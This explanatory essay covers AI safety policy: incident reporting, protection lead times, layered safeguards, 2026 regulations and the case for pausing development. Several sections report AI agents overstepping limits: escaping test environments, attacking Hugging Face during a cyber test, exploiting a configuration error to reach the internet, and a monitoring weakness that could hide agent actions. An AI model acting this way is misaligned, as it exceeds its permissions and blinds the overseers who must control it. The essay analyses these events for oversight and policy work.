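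Incident reporting lets companies learn from each other's experience. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) found that attackers seldom use just one platform and sometimes use several AI models in the same operation, so each developer sees only part of what they do. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covered misuse of other companies' tools as well as Google's.

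If companies compared their cases, they could also estimate how many malicious groups they all miss. Suppose one company identifies 100 groups and another identifies 80, with 20 on both lists. The second company has found a fifth of the first one's groups. If it found a fifth of all groups, there are about 400 in total (80 ÷ 0.2), and the two companies together have missed 240 of them. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. The estimate is accurate only if each company's chance of finding a group doesn't depend on whether the other has found it. If both tend to catch the same careless groups, the true total is higher than the estimate.

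Reports are most useful when they include near misses, the total number of uses, and how the company found each case. Without the number of uses, nobody can tell whether more cases mean a higher risk or just more use. Companies have reason to leave these details out because they can embarrass the company or help attackers. A government body could receive the full report in confidence and publish only the totals, much as Anthropic already shares some intelligence with the authorities. For biological misuse, waiting for a successful attack is unacceptable, so real-world evidence has to come from blocked requests and failed attempts.

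## Choosing which protections to start first

Some protections have to be ready before the first serious failure because nobody could repair the damage afterwards. Governments and companies must start these based on forecasts, and they can't start everything at once. A parliament can pass only so many laws in a year, and an engineer securing a data centre isn't available to a hospital.

### A schedule, slowest first

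The lead times below are rough judgements for a country or company starting with little in place. The last column lists signs of failure that someone could notice before a catastrophe.

| Protection | Target risk | Lead time | Who must act | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaties | Biological misuse, loss of control | 5 years or more | Governments | Suppliers or developers move to countries outside the treaty |
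| Vaccine research and spare factories | Biological misuse | Several years | Health ministries, drug makers | Factories miss the deadline in a practice run |
| Replacement of outdated equipment | Cyberattacks | 3 to 5 years | Hospitals, utilities and their funders | Inspectors find the same old systems every year |
| Disease surveillance | Biological misuse | 2 to 5 years | Health ministries | Doctors notice ordinary outbreaks before the system does |
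| Secure data centres | Theft of models, loss of control | About 3 years | Developers, security agencies | Hired intruders reach the model weights |
| Gene synthesis screening | Biological misuse | 1 to 3 years | Legislators, suppliers | Suspicious test orders get through |
| Protective equipment | Biological misuse | 1 to 3 years | Governments, employers | Stock expires and nobody replaces it |
| Limits on military and government AI | Seizure of power | 1 to 3 years | Legislators, armed forces | Systems follow an unlawful order in an exercise |
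| Counts of official decisions that no person reviews | Gradual loss of influence | 1 to 2 years | Statistical offices | Ministries can't supply the numbers |
| Fast patching and offline backups | Cyberattacks | Months | Owners of computer systems, software makers | A practice restoration takes weeks instead of a day |
| Monitoring of agents | Loss of control | Weeks to months | Developers | Outsiders discover an incident first |
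| Classifiers and user checks | Misuse of closed models | Weeks to months | Developers | Banned users return, or testers get harmful answers |

Laws can take longer than planned. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 but could not fine developers of general-purpose models under it until August 2026, more than five years later. In July 2023, Amodei asked the US Senate to require safety tests for new models. Congress had not passed such a law by late November 2026.

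A slow protection against a later risk sometimes has to start before a quick one against a present risk. Take a parliament with room for one safety bill in January 2027 and another in January 2028. One bill would limit bank payments. It would work immediately and prevent an average of $1 billion a year in losses from cyberattacks. The other would require gene synthesis screening, which takes two years to set up. It would prevent an average of $3 billion a year in harm, but only once dangerous models are widely available. These figures are invented. If such models arrive in January 2029, the two possible orders compare like this:

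| First bill | Payment limits work from | Screening works from | Cost of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment limits | January 2027 | January 2030 | $3 billion, from a year without screening |
| Screening | January 2028 | January 2029 | $1 billion, from a year without payment limits |

Screening should start first, even though cyberattacks are the present risk. If the dangerous models arrive in January 2030 instead, payment limits should start first, because screening will be ready in time either way. A parliament that doesn't know which date is right should start with screening if the chance of the earlier date is above a third, since a third of $3 billion is $1 billion. This holds even if the later date is more likely.

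Conflicts of this kind are less common than the example suggests. A regulator can often order payment limits without a new law, and a developer can add a classifier without asking anyone. Slow protections also tend to cost little in their first year, because that time is spent drafting, hiring and choosing sites. A government can therefore start several of them and cancel some if the forecasts change.

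Gene synthesis screening is probably the protection that legislatures should take up first. It needs a law and takes years to put in place, it works whichever AI model an attacker uses, and it would still be useful if AI turned out to add little to the danger. A secure data centre for AI models has no comparable use if the AI risk proves small, so the case for it depends much more on the forecasts.

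### Limiting models or helping society adapt

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts protections by where they interrupt the path to harm. A developer creates an ability, the ability spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use does some initial harm, and wider damage follows. Developers and governments can act on the first two steps by limiting which abilities models have and who gets them. Adaptation reduces harm at the later steps, once an ability exists and has spread. In an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, for example, the prospect of prosecution might deter the attacker, better network defences might stop the attack, and backup generators could keep hospitals running if it succeeded.

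Limits on models weaken over time because building a model with a given ability keeps getting cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. Inspectors there could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large garden. Limits also block good uses, such as vaccine research.

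In 2025, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, proposed that governments use what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between a clear forecast of a dangerous ability and its wide availability. They can lengthen the buffer by forecasting earlier or by temporarily delaying the spread. If a screening law takes two years and open models trail closed ones by six months, the government has to start 18 months before the first closed model has the ability. Delaying open release by another six months would reduce that to 12 months. Better forecasts can therefore help more than a longer gap between closed and open models, especially as AISI found that the gap in cyber ability had shrunk to between four and seven months.

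She estimated that the buffer for models that help novices create known pathogens had already begun in 2025. The later trial with 153 novices suggests that this help was further off than the developers' warnings implied. A government that took her advice would have had more time than it expected, which is much better than having less.

Adaptation also has serious limits. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely known. Hospitals, schools and small towns have to do much of the work of adapting, and many of them can't afford it. Toner is pessimistic about how society would cope if several new dangers arrived within a few years. She is much less hopeful that adaptation would work against loss of control, because people have no experience of machines more capable than themselves. Bernardi and colleagues apply their framework to AI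 systems that take over important decisions, and suggest that government agencies could remove harmful ones. That could work early on, but only if the agencies still have the power and staff to do it.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments should invest in resilience, which includes most of what Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation. They consider limits on access brittle because such limits depend on one chokepoint. If training suddenly became much cheaper, a country that had relied on those limits would have little other protection. They say governments neglect resilience because it needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies.

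Their best example is software that automatically searches programs for flaws. It has outperformed people for years and anyone can download it, yet it became mainly a tool for defenders. But early internet attacks also did billions of dollars in damage before defences improved, and the victims could recover and try again. An epidemic doesn't allow that kind of learning. For biology, it seems right to limit models as well, and to use the months this gains to build screening and surveillance. For loss of control, we have to rely more on limiting models, because it is much less clear what society could adapt to.

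### When three layers fail together

Both kinds of protection are more useful in combination, provided that they don't fail for the same reason. Take a model's refusals, a classifier that checks its answers and a monitor that looks for suspicious accounts, and assume that each misses 10 per cent of attacks. If their failures are independent, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all three:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent

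Now assume that a shared weakness defeats all three in 5 per cent of cases, and that they fail independently in the other 95 per cent:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051, or 5.1 per cent

About 51 attacks in 1,000 now succeed. A fourth layer with the same weakness would only reduce that to about 50. One that also misses 10 per cent of attacks, but doesn't have that weakness, would reduce it to about 5.

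Safeguards inside one product can easily share a weakness. The same trick might fool both the model and the classifier, or one wrong setting might turn off several safeguards. An attacker who moves to an open-weight model avoids all three layers. Gene synthesis screening is a good fourth layer because the supplier runs it on different computers and with different information.

Testing each layer separately would not reveal the problem, because each layer in the second case misses 14.5 per cent of attacks, which looks only slightly worse than 10 per cent. Testers need to attack the whole system and count how often several layers fail together. Even then, the 5 per cent figure may be too low, because attackers who discover the shared weakness will use it every time.

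### Is work on nearer risks good practice for later ones?

In his 2023 testimony, Amodei said long-term risks were too abstract and distant for policymakers to approach easily. He thought it might be best to address them indirectly, by dealing with more imminent risks that "serve as practice for them". If he was right, a ministry with little money could concentrate on cyberattacks and biological risks and still prepare for loss of control.

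The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents, and the European Commission did receive reports about agents that escaped from test environments in 2026, so the reporting system worked to some extent for a risk that Amodei had called long-term. But ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said Brussels still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A bank usually notices missing money, but a developer may not notice that an agent has left its test environment, so reporting escapes depends on better monitoring first.

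Testing for cyber abilities partly prepares teams to test for loss of control, because both require them to isolate computers, draw out what a model can do and work with outside evaluators. However, a test for loss of control also has to show what a model would do if it thought nobody was watching. Testing can itself be dangerous. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a cybersecurity test, so work on the nearer risk led directly to a loss-of-control incident.

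Security measures that stop criminals from stealing a model today would also make it harder for a hostile state to steal a more dangerous one later. But companies build most of these measures to keep outsiders out, whereas an AI agent starts inside with permission to use the systems.

Some of the most useful preparation was direct work on the distant risk. In the same testimony, Amodei mentioned that the Alignment Research Center was trying to develop tests of whether AI systems could escape control. Its testing team later became METR, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack three years after the testimony. If everyone had worked only on nearer risks, fewer people might have been able to investigate it.

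Amodei was therefore about half right. Practice on nearer risks builds teams, reporting channels and habits that are hard to create in an emergency, but it doesn't show people how to test a system that might be hiding something. It also does little to prevent the gradual loss of human influence, which may never produce an incident to report. A company could test how well its own practice carries over by secretly instructing an AI agent to break a harmless rule in a sealed environment and checking whether the team that watches for hackers notices.

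### Which risks current rules reach

California's rules have applied since January 2026. New York's follow in January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White's account of the final law.

| Rule | Binding? | Timing | What it asks of developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Yes | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security |
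| California's SB 53 | Yes | January 2026 | Published safety plans and incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | January 2027 | Published safety plans and incident reports |
| Illinois's law | Yes | Enacted by October 2026 | Safety audits |
| White House accord | No | Signed September 2026 | Internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight |
| Paris Call | No | Signed November 2026 | Disclosure of risks, and the means to shut models down |

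The EU has the strongest powers. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand documents, examine models and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of €1.5 billion.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a model can fall under the strictest duties if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Arab48 reports that an open licence doesn't exempt such a model, though models on the market before August 2025 have extra time to comply. The rules therefore formally cover these openly licensed models, but a fine imposed after release can't take a model back out of circulation.

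The Commission was quick to use its powers. In late August 2026, it sent its first formal requests for information, asking developers about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. On 6 November, it also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Staffing may limit what it can do. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that judged the responsible office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

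American states rely more on disclosure. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a wave of state laws that require safety plans and reports of critical incidents, with Illinois also requiring audits. In October 2026, California created a process for approving AI auditors. California's disclosure law covers the main sudden risks, but it leaves out harm that builds slowly because its definition is limited to single incidents.

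President Trump and executives of six companies signed the single-page White House accord of 29 September. The companies promise to monitor their models, including for unintended hacking, and to have an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee check that the controls work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. One company could therefore choose a demanding auditor and another a lenient one, and both would comply. Trump described this approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring, and the accord creates no new legal duties.

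The Paris Call of 9 November, published as the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), goes into more detail. Developers commit to having a way to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. The text is weaker on outside evaluation, which developers will support "where appropriate", and on incidents, where the signatories only recognise the value of better reporting and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help.

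The Dutch government lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories of the Paris Call. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that a French safety group thinks the declaration is too weak. That criticism is fair, since the declaration sets no shared limit on risk and no penalty. But governments can agree on a promise in weeks, and it can be useful in the meantime if they go on to draft a law.

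Congress could turn some of these promises into legal duties. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It could also stop states from adding their own duties in the same areas. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors now wants stricter state laws to survive. That version would be safer, because a weaker federal law could otherwise undo protections that states have spent years putting in place.

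Of the 12 protections in the schedule, these rules mainly support the three that developers control: secure data centres, monitoring of agents, and classifiers with user checks. They don't require hospitals to replace old computers or gene synthesis companies to check their customers. The part of the AI Act most relevant to gradual loss of influence requires human oversight of high-risk uses of AI, such as decisions about jobs and public benefits. The EU has postponed those duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

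## When to slow or pause development

If a protection won't be ready in time, a company or government can try to delay the danger. Suppose a data centre will be secure in 12 months, but the first model that a hostile state would badly want to steal is due in six. If the builders can't finish sooner, the developer can train the model later. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed part of their work in 2026, and each decided for itself what to stop and when to restart.

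### Acting on incomplete evidence

A pause is most useful before any harm occurs, when nobody can yet prove that it is necessary. This is the hardest case of what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Slowing down on weak evidence may sacrifice medical advances and income for no benefit, but proof may not come until a disaster happens.

Amodei relates this to the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected serious dangers but didn't know what form they would take, so it decided to support disclosure laws rather than stricter rules. By June 2026 he wanted binding rules and worried that governments' first steps were at least a year behind the technology.

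In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) also explains why he thought a pause made little sense in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone in a significant way, so researchers studying such behaviour would have had little to work with. That is a fair point about alignment research, but an extra year would have helped with building secure data centres and drafting gene synthesis laws, neither of which requires a dangerous model.

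Weak evidence can still justify a pause. Suppose a warning sign is right only one time in 20, a real danger would cost $1 trillion if nobody fixed it, and a pause long enough to fix it costs $5 billion. The expected benefit is ten times the cost:

0.05 × $1,000 billion = $50 billion

But 19 out of 20 such pauses would prove unnecessary, and after the first ten, staff and investors might refuse another. Developers can reduce this problem by keeping early pauses narrow and publishing what they find.

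### Five ways to slow down

| Option | What should trigger it | What it buys | What to do in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay a release | Tests find a dangerous ability or weak safeguards | Time before the public gets the model | Repair the safeguards and let defenders use the model first |
| Stop one training run | A model breaks out of its environment or cheats in a serious way | Containment of that model | Find the cause and try to reproduce it |
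| Pause a kind of research | The same fault could appear in many runs, or research outpaces the people checking it | Weeks or months before the next generation | Improve monitoring, security and alignment |
| Slow the whole industry | Several companies approach a danger that none can afford to wait out alone | Months, perhaps a year or two | Set common standards and build public protections |
| Verified international halt | Nobody can show that people would keep control of the next systems | Years, if countries comply | Solve the control problem and agree on how to restart |

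Delaying a release does nothing to prevent harm inside the company. As ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out, the developer's models keep getting more capable during the delay. Governments have already forced some delays. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6.

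Pausing a single activity can be almost routine. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, staff should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious security alert is a false alarm, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). This is a sensible default, because a needless pause wastes a few hours of computing, whereas agents in a real break-in can do a lot of damage in that time.

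### What OpenAI and Anthropic tried in 2026

In February, Anthropic dropped an earlier promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under version 3.0 of its scaling policy, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This has some logic, since a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. But leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waits for a significant lead may never pause.

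The 2026 break-ins by AI agents changed the companies' behaviour within months. In August, Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The table lists the main steps OpenAI took after the Hugging Face attack, along with Anthropic's later delay.

| Company | What it stopped | Dates | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it meant to release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Over |
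| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Over |
| OpenAI | Training and tool use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Over |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, shelved in September | Shelved, with no new date announced at the time |
| Anthropic | First stage of training for its next model | November to January at the earliest | Continuing |

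The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

OpenAI paused frontier model training in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. It then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training after 11 days. It said it had found no route that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

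That was a good use of the time, because OpenAI tried to reproduce the failure instead of just declaring it fixed. The outside evidence is weaker. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had separately found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had restarted training three weeks earlier.

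On 30 November, Amodei said that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with progress on safety by then (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its general abilities. The delay was not a response to any particular incident, and smaller research projects continue. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are following, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

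Outsiders can't verify the delay because they never saw the original start date. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this criticism and adds that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock-market filing of 26 October. It still argues that Anthropic did postpone something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

### Proposals to slow the whole industry

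On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The letter later had 1,224 signatories. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, because society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

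*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, points out that the employees who signed the letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. That makes their request easier to accept under uncertainty, because a government can fund ways to count chips or inspect training runs before it knows whether it will need them.

The signatories argue that no company or country can slow AI down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by continuing whatever its rival does, because it avoids losing customers to a rival that continues and wins them from one that pauses. This holds even if both would prefer to slow down together. The pauses of 2026 suggest that a company can withstand stopping alone for a few weeks, but not that it could do so for a year.

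In his September essay, Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, that democratic governments and companies agree on standards and limits on the pace of development, and that the United States seek an agreement with China. Without the evaluators, nobody could tell whether a rival was keeping its promises. Amodei thought an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He also wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

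In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for a law: risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of the most capable models. For the speed limit, he suggested that a much more capable new model should not help improve later ones for its first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, with exceptions for safety work.

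The same day, OpenAI proposed shared thresholds to limit how far AI can surpass people. It did not explain what governments should do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. Amodei's plan is stronger here because he wants regulators to be able to block a dangerous model.

Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down immediately. His third Hinton Lecture proposes measures ranging from transparency and shared safety standards to international coordination. He wants to use the time to build the security, governance and risk management that would let people slow down later, when the danger is greater. Waiting could make slowing down harder. He told Patel that, besides the risk of theft, a company's own risk assessments might not reveal a problem in time.

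A company that has never stopped a major training run may discover in an emergency that it doesn't know which systems to switch off or who has the authority to do it. This is the best argument against preparing the tools for a pause and leaving them unused. Short pauses are useful practice, even if the first few turn out to be unnecessary.

### How much time would these measures buy?

Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, has modelled several of Amodei's measures. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median delays, all with wide uncertainty:

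| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait before each new model helps with research | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later |

By contrast, he estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay will put off dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay, so the next model starts training later but learns faster. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to each new model.

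Amodei calls the six weeks very substantial and says the smaller projects make up for only part of them. He and Lifland can't both be right about the size of the effect. If Lifland is right, the delay barely reduces Anthropic's lead but also gives society hardly any extra time, so moving more than 100 people to safety work probably matters more than the new start date.

Lifland wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would want American companies to resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. He doubts that a domestic slowdown is enough, because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years. Others would go further, and more than 50,000 people have signed an open letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence, according to the AI Safety Newsletter.

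### The case against slowing down

If American companies slow down, rivals may gain on them, and the usual fear is that China would take the lead. But if American companies only held finished models back for longer, the gap might barely change, because Chinese companies would also have to wait longer to copy them. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods.

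Limits on computing would reduce the lead more, though perhaps less than people expect. If each step up in ability takes ten times as much computing, a company that gives up half its computing loses only about 0.3 of a step (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.30). These are good reasons to think that the United States could slow down on its own for a few months, but they don't support doing so for several years, and the theft of an unreleased model could end the lead immediately. Whether an agreement with China is necessary therefore depends largely on how long a pause safety requires.

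Such an agreement would be difficult to reach and to verify. One expert thinks getting companies and countries to slow down could be harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War, according to CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026). In September, China dismissed the American calls for pacing as a "Cold War tactic" (TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*). Inspectors would also have to tell forbidden training from ordinary computing, which may use the same chips in the same building. The United States and China have since begun to set up an incident hotline, a much smaller step that could help them learn to share information.

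**Benefits arrive later.** Amodei's own father died of a disease that became curable a few years afterwards, and a slowdown could do the same to other families. Suppose a one-year delay costs a million lives that AI-assisted medicine would have saved. To save as many lives on average, the delay would have to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills 800 million people, about a tenth of humanity, by 0.125 percentage points:

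1 million ÷ 800 million = 0.00125

The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the risk of such a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3 per cent, or 1 per cent if AI progress is rapid. The delay would have to remove about 40 per cent of the risk at the lower estimate but only 12.5 per cent at the higher one, so the case for a long pause is much stronger if progress is rapid. Delaying one risky kind of training would also cause far fewer deaths than halting everything, because doctors and scientists could keep using existing models.

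**Big companies may benefit.** In *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, Allyn (2026) reports that critics fear a slowdown would entrench the leading companies just as others are trying to catch up. If only the leaders slowed down, smaller companies would have more time to catch up. The criticism is stronger against rules that stop every company from advancing, or that only rich companies can afford to follow. Amodei wants the rules he proposes to cover only developers at or near the frontier, but he leaves regulators to decide which developers those are.

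An agreement between competitors to slow down could also count as an illegal cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful. A law that set the pace for everyone would avoid this problem.

Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, are sceptical of calls to slow down. Nvidia earns money when others build more AI systems, but a slowdown could also suit AI developers whose next models cost billions to train, so motives are a poor guide to who is right. In September, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. Separate decisions by companies can work for faults that a company finds and takes seriously, but they do not protect against the company that cares least about safety.

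### When to restart, and how a pause can fail

A developer should write down the conditions for restarting before it stops, while it has less reason to choose easy ones. After an escape, for example, it could require that:

- staff know how the agent got out and have closed that route;
- new agents, given a strong reason to escape, fail to do so without setting off an alarm;
- outside evaluators repeat the test and check the repairs;
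- someone can shut down the whole run within minutes, and has practised doing it.

By OpenAI's own account, its September restart met much of the first two conditions. OpenAI also said it had improved its shutdown systems, but METR and Redwood had not confirmed the fixes to the weaknesses they found. Anthropic has given broader reasons for its delay, saying it wants better security for its model weights and better alignment. Security is easier to test, since the company can hire people to try to steal the weights. No test can yet show that a model would behave well when it thought nobody was watching, so Anthropic would need to explain what evidence of alignment it will accept instead.

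An industry-wide slowdown would have to set the same conditions for every company, and a regulator would have to judge whether they were met. A fixed end date alone would be dangerous because companies could wait it out. With no date at all, companies would have more reason to cheat if they saw no way to satisfy the regulator. A reasonable compromise would be to set a date for a public review and publish the tests companies would have to pass.

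A pause can fail even if everyone respects it. A company that keeps buying chips and refining its methods during a six-month halt can train a much bigger model the day it ends, so the danger increases in one jump instead of several smaller ones. Work can also move to projects that the rules exempt. Anthropic's 14-day rule allows a new model to help with safety research, but a better way to find mistakes in a model's reasoning improves safety and also makes the next model more capable. Anthropic decides whether such work counts as safety research, so its embedded evaluators should check those decisions.
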